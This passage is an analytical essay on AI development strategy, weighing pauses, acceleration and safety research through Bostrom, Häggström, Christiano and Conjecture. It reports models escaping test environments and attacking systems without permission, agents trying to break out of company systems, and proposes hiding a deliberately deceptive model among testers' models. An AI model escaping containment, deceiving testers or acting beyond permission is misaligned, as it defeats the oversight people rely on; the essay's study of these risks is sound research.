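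Bostrom and Gan also disagree about how dangerous a finished but undeployed system is. Bostrom's pause comes before full deployment, when researchers have the system in a constrained environment. If containment works, they can study it for months without much state hazard. Gan thinks the state hazard is highest at this point, and he imagines systems already at work in the world. The breakouts of 2026 are a reason for caution about containment, since models escaped from test environments that developers believed were isolated. An AGI would presumably be better at finding such weaknesses.

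A late pause also requires a developer that is able to pause. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer pause for as long as its lead lasts, because this needs no new regulator and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he adds that current leads are a few months at most and that it isn't clear who is ahead. A race to AGI could easily end with no developer in the lead. A developer that then wanted to pause for a year of safety research would have to get its rivals or a government to agree, when the system is most valuable and the pressure to deploy it is greatest.

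### Häggström's objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's conclusions reckless. His first complaint is that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although much of Bostrom's earlier work was about the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom states this limitation openly, but Häggström calls the statement "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish an argument for speed and then, if anyone objects, say he was only working out what one moral perspective implies.

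The omission also affects the substance of Bostrom's argument. If people who might exist in the future count, extinction is far worse than the loss of everyone alive now, while a delay of a few decades matters comparatively little. Bostrom notes that he showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile from this perspective if they reduce the risk of extinction. The case for hurrying to AGI would then depend mostly on other dangers, such as an engineered pandemic that advanced AI might prevent. The case for a pause just before deployment would remain, because researchers would still learn most from the real system, and the best pause would probably be longer.

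Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures how long and how well people live, and largely ignores what they want. Few people would accept a high chance of dying within years for a chance of living to 1,000. One version of Bostrom's analysis does include some risk aversion, which lengthens the waiting times only modestly. But he takes its strength from studies of ordinary health decisions, which may be a poor guide to a gamble with everyone's life.

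In Bostrom's simplest model, when safety research makes no progress, the best choice is to launch immediately even at a 95% risk of killing everyone. Häggström uses this result to show how far the reasoning can go. But the result is fragile, because if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice becomes never launching, whether the risk is 95% or 50%. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

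Häggström's most important objection is that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He thinks Bostrom's silence on this suggests an elitist attitude. A defender of Bostrom could answer that a halt also imposes a risk on people without their consent, since some will die of diseases that AI might have cured. But those people already face that risk, whereas building the system exposes everyone to a new one. The objection is strong against a company that decides alone to go ahead, and it would apply equally if the same company paused late and then decided alone to resume.

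These objections concern how much risk is worth taking and who may decide. People who agree with Häggström on both questions still need to know p to tell whether a halt followed by a sprint would increase or reduce the risk, because the objections don't address whether a fast advance is more dangerous than a slow one.

### What could reveal p

Catastrophes can't provide the data, but near misses might. These include models that escape a test environment, attack a system without permission or get through safety checks with a serious fault. If researchers could compare two periods that differed only in speed, they could calculate

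p = ln(ratio of monthly incidents) / ln(ratio of speeds).

When progress is twice as fast, p is 1 if the number of serious incidents each month doubles and 2 if it quadruples. Even a modest number of incidents would help researchers estimate p. Starting from 10 a month, they could fairly easily tell a rise to 20 from a rise to 40, but starting from one, they couldn't reliably tell a rise to two from a rise to four.

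Periods of AI development differ in much more than speed. Models in 2026 were more capable than those of 2025 and did more work without supervision, while outside investigators watched them more closely. Each of these changes could raise the number of reported incidents even if speed made no difference, and improvements in safety research could hide a real effect of speed.

An experiment could avoid much of this. A company could give two teams the same series of model upgrades and the same number of safety testers, but one team would get an upgrade every month and the other every four months. The organisers would plant known faults in the upgrades and count how many each team missed. If both teams had missed the same number by the end, that would suggest a p of 1. If the team with monthly upgrades had missed four times as many, that would suggest a p of 2.

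The answer probably depends on how busy the testers are. Suppose they can check 10 changes a month and every unchecked change carries the same risk. At eight changes a month, they miss nothing. Going from 12 to 24 changes raises the number of unchecked ones from two to 14, so p is about 2.8. Going from 100 to 200 raises it from 90 to 190, so p is only about 1.1. Speed is therefore most harmful just after developers start making changes faster than testers can check them, as Anthropic's developers did before its freeze in April 2026.

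There are also reasons why p might be lower than 1. If each advance carries about the same risk regardless of its size, a developer takes that risk four times by making four small advances but only once by making a single large one. Faster progress might also come with AI systems that check new models as quickly as other AI systems produce them. A company could test this by repeating the experiment with automated testers whose computing power grows with the pace of the upgrades.

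An experiment with planted faults measures how speed affects known kinds of mistakes. Some of the worst step hazards might be new, such as a model that learns to deceive its testers at a capability nobody has studied. To study these, researchers could hide a model built to deceive among ordinary ones and measure how much longer testers need to find it as the models get more capable. If that time grows quickly, a pace that was safe for one generation of models will be too fast for the next.

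## Does capability work done for the sake of safety repay the time it costs?

Researchers who advance AI capabilities for the sake of safety, whether to close a gap early or to make a safer method competitive, leave everyone less time to prepare. Christiano thinks people get some of this time back later, when it may be more useful. Whether the work is worthwhile depends on how much time they get back and how much more useful it is.

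### Christiano's break-even sum

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, calls it "obviously bad" to speed up public progress towards AGI if unaligned AGI has more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Conjecture allows for exceptions, but wants overwhelming evidence for each one. Christiano agreed in the discussion that faster progress was probably harmful by 2023, but he thought the harm was smaller than it looked, because faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later.

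Suppose research makes AI look a year more advanced than it otherwise would. Christiano found it plausible that this would bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year. Progress also depends on better chips, growing investment, newly trained researchers and companies building products. More impressive AI speeds all of these up, but they still take time, so they don't all move forward by a full year. People lose a year now and get half a year back later, when AI is more advanced. That half year makes up for the lost year if time then is worth twice as much for safety as time now.

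Let r be the share of the lost time that people get back, and v the value of a year later relative to a year now. Measured in years of present time, a one-year acceleration is worth

r·v − 1.

| Share regained (r) | Value of later time (v) | Net result in present years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | +1 |
| 0 | Any | −1 |

The less time people regain, the more valuable that time has to be. If they regain a quarter of the time they lost, v has to be at least 4.

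This r is closely related to the share of lost progress that developers make up after a halt. If they catch up because chips and money kept accumulating during the halt, they should also slow down after getting ahead of these resources. So people who oppose a pause because progress would soon catch up should think that acceleration loses little time, and people who think a pause gains lasting time should think that acceleration loses a lot.

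There is a little evidence on r. In the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a researcher at AI Impacts described unpublished work comparing two models of technological progress. In one, an underlying trend determines progress, so an unusually large advance today doesn't help predict later progress (r = 1). In the other, advances accumulate, and a large one brings every later milestone closer (r = 0). The data for AI and other technologies fitted the second model better, since a large advance didn't seem to change the percentage rate of progress afterwards. But the dataset was small, the researcher hadn't done rigorous statistics, and most of the trends were exponential, so the result may not apply to a technology that is about to slow down. The researcher still guessed that Christiano was right.

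### When acceleration stopped paying

Christiano gives two reasons for a v above 1. As the danger gets closer, investment in safety and other kinds of adaptation both increase greatly, and safety research becomes much more useful. He thought most of the safety community's work was no more than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, though he didn't think this was true of the work on average.

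On this basis, he thought faster progress had been good for the world until around GPT-3, in 2020, and had probably been harmful since. If somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, developers might have reached the AI of early 2023 by 2018. They would already have found the easy improvements and started doing large training runs, so further scaling would be slower. The world would also have had longer to respond. Conjecture largely agreed about the early years but put the turning point at GPT-2, because it thought GPT-2 and GPT-3 had committed the field to scaling up general language models. Without them, Conjecture argued, researchers might have settled on a safer approach, such as dividing problems among small specialised systems. If that is right, the formula leaves out a harm, since an early advance can change which method everyone uses.

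Acceleration eventually stops being worthwhile because v, the value of a regained year relative to a lost one, falls as dangerous AI gets closer. Suppose that the value of a year doubles every two years, and that people regain the lost time just before dangerous AI arrives. Then v is 8 with six years left, 4 with four years left, and 2 with two years left. If people regain a quarter of the lost time, acceleration is worthwhile until four years before dangerous AI arrives. If they regain half, it is worthwhile until two years before. Whether a particular advance was worthwhile therefore depends on an arrival date that nobody knows. Christiano thought it fairly likely that he would look back on even the progress of 2023 as beneficial, because good safety work hadn't started until there were systems in which people could study the risks. But he said that current progress could be very harmful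 if catastrophically risky AI was close.

### Whether small accelerations add up

Conjecture first objects that there is no clear line between closing a gap and discovering a new capability. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to write out its intermediate steps. According to Conjecture, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on a language model, knew the technique a few years before most people did. Once it became public, companies started training their models to do it. Conjecture thinks the delay slowed progress drastically.

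Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind, replied that Christiano already accepted that closing a gap advances capabilities, and was claiming that the advance also has a benefit. Another reply was that the history was wrong, because AI companies had often discussed the method and it became popular when models became good enough to use it. On this account, the delay had almost no effect on when powerful AI would arrive.

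Conjecture also argues that small accelerations compound. The post has a graph of exponential progress in which a slightly higher curve reaches the first lethal AGI much sooner. Shah objected that the increase wasn't small at all, since it equalled everything the whole field would achieve in a third to a half of the time remaining. If capability grows as C = C₀e^(kt), an improvement that multiplies it by m brings every later milestone forward by

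ln(m)/k.

If capability doubles every year, a 10% improvement brings a milestone forward by about 50 days, whether that milestone is one year or 20 years away.

Conjecture answered that the graph was only meant to remind people of compounding, and gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of investment. At 20% a year, that grows to about $12.4 billion in a decade. But if the rest of the field also grows by 20% a year, the extra investment stays the same fraction of the total.

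Shah's point holds for any process whose speed depends only on the level it has reached. In such a process, an advance brings the whole future forward by only the time the field would have taken to make the same advance. This is also a problem for Christiano, because none of that time is recovered later (r = 0), so the acceleration is a pure loss however valuable later time is. Christiano's argument works only if some inputs run on their own schedule, as chip factories do. Conjecture's argument requires an advance to bring in money or talent sooner than the same level of capability otherwise would have, which would make r negative.

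Conjecture is right that many small accelerations add up. If a hundred research groups each bring powerful AI forward by three days, it arrives most of a year sooner. But any safety benefits of their work add up too, which is a reason to estimate both rather than assume that the net effect is bad.

### Incentives and the burden of proof

Capability research brings money, prestige and publications, so Conjecture expects people to find plausible excuses for it more easily than good reasons against it. One group can also do the work without anyone else's agreement, so the most optimistic group decides whether it happens. Conjecture therefore wants a much higher standard of evidence for this work than for other research.

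Shah hadn't seen these incentives where he worked. He thought the alignment researchers he knew felt more pressure in the other direction, from discomfort about contributing to a possible disaster and from friends who admired safety work. A commenter who worked at OpenAI disagreed, saying that capability research was much easier to fund and that the pull of wishful thinking was strong. Both accounts may be accurate, since the two worked in different places. The objection applies more strongly to a company that needs revenue to survive than to an academic choosing a project. It is a reason to distrust the company's own estimates of r and v and to want outsiders to make them, but we can't infer the true values from it.

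The same commenter said that closing a gap is clearly good only if somebody would almost certainly close it anyway, closing it early has no other effect on later progress, and it isn't the last obstacle to AGI. The second condition fails if an impressive demonstration leads investors to spend more, or if having longer to experiment gives researchers new ideas.

The commenter imagined a button for a world in which AGI is certain to arrive in a known number of years, say ten. Pressing it produces five years of capability progress at once, then none for five years, after which research continues as it would have. People get all the lost time back and spend it with more advanced systems to study, so r is 1 and pressing the button is good whenever v is above 1. At the other extreme, the gap is the only thing preventing AGI, and closing it uses up all the time that was left. Real cases lie in between.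 The commenter expected capability work to do more harm than good in most of them, and Shah complained that people had asserted this without arguing for it.

### The side effects of ordinary safety work

Most safety researchers don't aim to advance capabilities, but their work may do so anyway. Another comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* estimates this harm as A × B × C. A is the share of all AI researchers who work on safety, which the comment puts at 1% or 10%, depending on who counts. B is how much they accelerate capabilities as a share of what they would if they worked on capabilities directly, which the comment guesses is 10%. C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. The comment uses 10 for C, because safety research is only one of many useful things that happen in a month.

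With A at 10%, a year of safety work brings capabilities forward by 1% of a year, or about 3.7 days. That does as much harm as losing 37 days of safety research, so the side effects cancel about 10% of the work's value. With A at 1%, they cancel about 1%.

The result depends heavily on B. According to the comment, many people in the safety community would put B nearer to 100%, and nearer to ten times for the best alignment work.

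| B | Cost if A = 1% | Cost if A = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

The comment's own best guess is about 1%, because capability research is less than 30% of what brings powerful AI closer, and much of the rest comes from chips and experience with products. It also warns that if researchers ruled out 30% of safety topics to avoid advancing capabilities, they would crowd into the remaining ones, which it guesses is at least two to four times as bad as cutting all safety work by 30%.

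C probably isn't fixed either. According to the comment, it should rise as the rest of the world starts adapting to AI, because losing a month then means losing more useful preparation. If C had reached 30 by 2026, the original range of 1–10% would be 3–30%.

This estimate is reassuring about safety projects with accidental side effects, but not about deliberate capability work, where B is at least 1 by definition. One participant in the thread considered deliberate acceleration the much bigger issue and thought OpenAI's contribution was probably bad for humanity's survival. The participant thought Anthropic's might be good, because by early 2023 it had accelerated the field less and had a more credible claim to be safer than its rivals. But they felt uneasy about Anthropic's plan and wouldn't have pursued it themselves. Conjecture asked why anyone should then think the plan was good on balance.

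### RLHF and ChatGPT

The best-documented dispute about a real case concerns RLHF, the training on human ratings that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. A critic in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, with an effect comparable to $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. The critic attributed most of this effect to RLHF because it was the only substantial difference they saw between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and said that hardly any other developer had been preparing to use it.

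Christiano thought ordinary training on examples of good conversations would have had nearly the same effect as RLHF. He had seen comparisons of OpenAI models with and without RLHF in which the difference was real but modest. He thought it mattered more that anyone could easily talk to the model and see how good it was, but that people would probably have noticed its quality by the release of GPT-4 anyway.

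In early 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that it had apparently trained without RLHF. The chatbot behaved so badly that the critic called it economically unviable. Another participant blamed poor training instead, since earlier models without RLHF hadn't shown some of the same faults. So the episode doesn't settle how much RLHF mattered.

The two sides came closer once they compared numbers. The critic put total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano accepted that. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks in all. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because much of the new money would go directly into building AGI and a race might have much larger effects.

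These guesses imply values of r. GPT-4 came out about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If the public would otherwise have discovered what language models could do when GPT-4 came out, ChatGPT brought the discovery forward by that much.

| AGI arrives sooner by | Share of the 15 weeks regained (r) | Value of later time needed to break even (v) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | 0.93 | 1.1 |
| 4 weeks | 0.73 | 1.4 |
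| 8 weeks | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 16 weeks | −0.07 | None is enough |

By Christiano's figures, ChatGPT was worthwhile even if later time is only slightly more valuable, but by the critic's worst figure, people regained no time. The inputs are guesses from a comment thread, and GPT-4 might have caused less excitement than ChatGPT did, so the discovery would then have come even later. Still, the table shows that the dispute depends on whether the race after ChatGPT brought AGI forward by less time than ChatGPT had brought the excitement forward.

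The formula leaves out the critic's other worry, that ChatGPT brought more companies into the race and made regulation harder. More competitors could make later time less valuable, because each would be less able to stop when its tests go badly.

### When safety improves along with capability

B is high when a safety technique also makes the model better at everything else. Some safety researchers say this is rare in several fields, including making models resist deliberately misleading inputs, finding hidden backdoors in them, and detecting unusual behaviour. B is very high for RLHF. *When is AI safety research harmful* describes how safety work that also helps to sell a product could backfire. Without basic safety research, nobody would buy weak AI systems to clean their houses, because the systems would hurt people. The research makes these systems sellable, and AI may then look safe until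 its abilities suddenly increase.

If a safety score rises whenever models get more capable, ordinary product work will raise it, and safety researchers add little by working on it. They add most where a problem persists or worsens as models improve. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, did better than its predecessor on OpenAI's test of unauthorised attacks but worse on the UK AI Security Institute's. One pair of models can't establish a general pattern, but developers who track only tests like OpenAI's could easily mistake capability gains for progress on safety.

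### Whether better models make safety research more productive

The value of v depends largely on how much more safety researchers can do with better models. The incidents of 2026 are evidence that they can do more, because researchers could study models that broke out of test environments, which nobody could have done with GPT-3. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that there is already enough to study. Nobody can explain how today's models work, so researchers could stay busy for years without a more powerful one. If safety research is limited by researchers' time, v may be close to 1, and acceleration is worthwhile only if people regain almost all the time they lose.

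There is plenty of unfinished safety work on existing models, but a weak model may not have the faults that will matter in a strong one. We could test how much this matters by counting how many of the safety methods that work on today's models came from research on much weaker ones. If most did, early years of safety research are worth nearly as much as later ones.

Better models can also do some of the research, as OpenAI's agents did when they tried to break out of the company's systems during the September pause. That result is easy to check, because an agent either gets out or doesn't. An AI's claim that another model is honest is much harder to check, particularly if the two models might share the same faults. Automation may therefore raise v a great deal for security but much less for the hardest alignment problems.

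The same systems can speed up capability research, which reduces r. Suppose automation makes both kinds of research ten times as fast. A month near the end then contains ten times as much safety research, so v rises tenfold. But if people would have regained six months because developers had more research to do, that research now takes about 18 days, so r falls to a tenth of what it was. The product r·v is unchanged, so automation has done nothing to make up for the original acceleration. Automation helps if it speeds up safety research more than capability research, or if developers still have to wait for chips and power stations, which AI can't speed up as easily. It makes things worse if the later time was useful because legislatures and treaty negotiators needed it, since they would have 18 days instead of six months.
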